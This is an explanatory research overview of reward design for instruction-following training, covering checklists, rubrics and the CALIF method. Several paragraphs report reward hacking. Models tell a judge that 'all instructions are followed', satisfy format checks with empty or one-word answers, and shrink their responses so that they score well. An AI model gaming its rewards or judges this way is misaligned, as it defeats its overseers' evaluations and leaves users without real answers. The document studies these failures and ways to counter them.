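The same large model wrote the responses in the second row and did the judging in the third and fifth, so the checklist seems to make its feedback more useful. But when training began from the base model instead, fine-tuning on reference responses scored higher on FollowBench than training with the checklist, with 55.8% against 51.7%. Scoring all 130,000 requests took about four days on eight processors.

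*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses similar lists, called rubrics, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its requests include long conversations and standing instructions from a developer. One trained model writes the rubrics and another judges the responses. When a response earned a reward only if it met every criterion, training raised the share of test requests on which Llama 4 Maverick satisfied the whole rubric from 51.4% to 58.1%. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave 53.6%, but the test also gives no partial credit, which favors the stricter reward.

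A model can exploit weaknesses in the judge that scores it. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge accepted them as true. The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and one against unfinished responses. Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response directly address the request.

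### Full marks for an empty answer

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe an instruction that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets. If the program checks only for the brackets, a model can earn the reward by writing "<<title>>". They added a judge that checks whether the response serves the request's purpose, and gave a reward only if both checks passed. On prompts designed to elicit such shortcuts, the share of responses that used one fell from 14.5% to 7.6%.

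Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how much the plain reward harms answer quality. They used Pyatkin and colleagues' data to train Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, training each Qwen3 model both with and without reasoning. Averaged over these five settings, compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10 by how well each response answered the request.

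In one case, a user asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a reasonable explanation that met the requirement. After training, it answered "config". Quality also fell more widely, by an average of 2.05 points where the model met the requirement only after training, and by 1.26 points even where it had already complied.

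A probable reason is that longer answers have more chances to break a requirement. If full explanations avoid excessive repetition 80% of the time and one-word answers always do, the one-word answers earn a higher average reward. In another experiment, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026, *LIFT*) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, and its median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and later to 18. When the median was 28.5 words, the model's IFBench score had risen from 27.0% to 43.0%, while its scores on two broader tests had fallen slightly.

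Goldstein and colleagues also built training data in which the reward covers content. Each prompt asks for a document on some topic, and a judge checks whether each section discusses what the prompt specifies. Training on this data avoided the collapse in length but brought little improvement outside their own test, with gains of 0.8 points on IFBench and at most 0.9 on the broader tests. The prompts also differed from IFTrain's in topic and format, although a version with a more similar format avoided the collapse too.

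Similar failures occur in much larger models. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request from IFBench, and three judges gave its answer an average score of 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This counts as a success on IFBench, but the judges gave it 2.00. Among the frontier models in the study, those with higher compliance tended to give worse answers. This supports the earlier suggestion that some models score lower on IFBench partly because they put a useful answer ahead of an odd restriction.

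### The half that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x now stand for the request without its added requirements, c for the requirements and y for the response. Then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(y | x) + log p(c | y, x) − log p(c | x)

This is the decomposition from the first section, with the requirements in place of the instruction. The last term is the same for every response, so a good response needs a high sum of the other two. The program's check stands in for p(c | y, x) because it tests whether the response meets the requirements. The reward leaves out p(y | x), which measures how plausible the response is as an answer to the request. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," meets the number requirement, but few people would expect it after a request for an explanation.

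A model can earn the program's full reward while ignoring the request, because the reward covers only the requirements. Imitation has the opposite weakness. The standard loss constrains only the total of its terms, so a model that translates everything into French can do well on the first term while ignoring the instruction.

The obvious correction is to reward plausibility as well. Yoon and colleagues measure it by the average log-probability that the model before this training, p₀, gives to each of the response's T tokens after the request alone:

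ℓ(y) = (1/T) Σₜ log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Simply adding a bonus that rises with ℓ created a new shortcut. The model wrote long, repetitive responses, which are easy to predict and so have a high average probability. Their method, CALIF, therefore sets two bounds. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its requirements and another to the request alone. The values of ℓ for these responses give the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the upper bound, ℓ₁. If v is the share of requirements met, the reward is

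- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between the bounds and v is above 0
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Take the requirement to include exactly five numbers, with invented bounds of −1.5 and −1.0.

| Response | ℓ | Program's reward | CALIF's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation with seven numbers | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full explanation with five numbers | −1.3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| "No. 0 1 2 3 4," | −6.0 | 1 | 1 |
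| Five numbers and one phrase repeated many times | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains two full explanations and two bare lists, and all four comply, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With the program's reward alone, all four advantages would be 0. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages in this group as a bonus of 0.1, which may be why quality held up at every bonus size the team tried, from 0.001 to 1.

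Across the five settings, CALIF raised compliance from 27.0% to 34.6% and quality slightly, to 4.59. The compliance gain was less than half that of the plain reward, though part of the difference was probably due to empty answers that met the requirements. On three tests with broader requirements, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the plain reward did so in 14.

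The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes.

| Training | Compliance (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average ℓ | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's reward only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus that rises with ℓ | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
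| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point was a poor substitute for CALIF, because a penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98 raised compliance to only 23.0%. Adding a judge's bonus for good answers worked better. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu 3 scored higher on quality than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but met fewer requirements (26.9% against 29.8%). The bonus had an advantage on quality because the judge used the same scoring prompt as the test. CALIF needs no judge, only the copy of the original model that GRPO usually keeps in memory.

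Bayes' rule doesn't fully justify the method, because it concerns the probability of the whole response, while CALIF uses an average per token. A bare list of ten tokens with log-probabilities of −6 each totals −60, and a 400-token explanation averaging −1.3 per token totals −520, so Bayes' rule, applied literally, would favor the list. Averaging works because it removes this preference for short text, and the bounds then rule out text that is too easy to predict.

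The lower bound may also fail to separate good answers from bad ones when a requirement is very unusual. If every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, any compliant answer will be improbable given the request alone. The model's attempt before training, which sets the bound, would probably break the rule and read like ordinary prose. A clever alphabetical answer would then fall below the bound and earn the same reward as a string of random words in alphabetical order.
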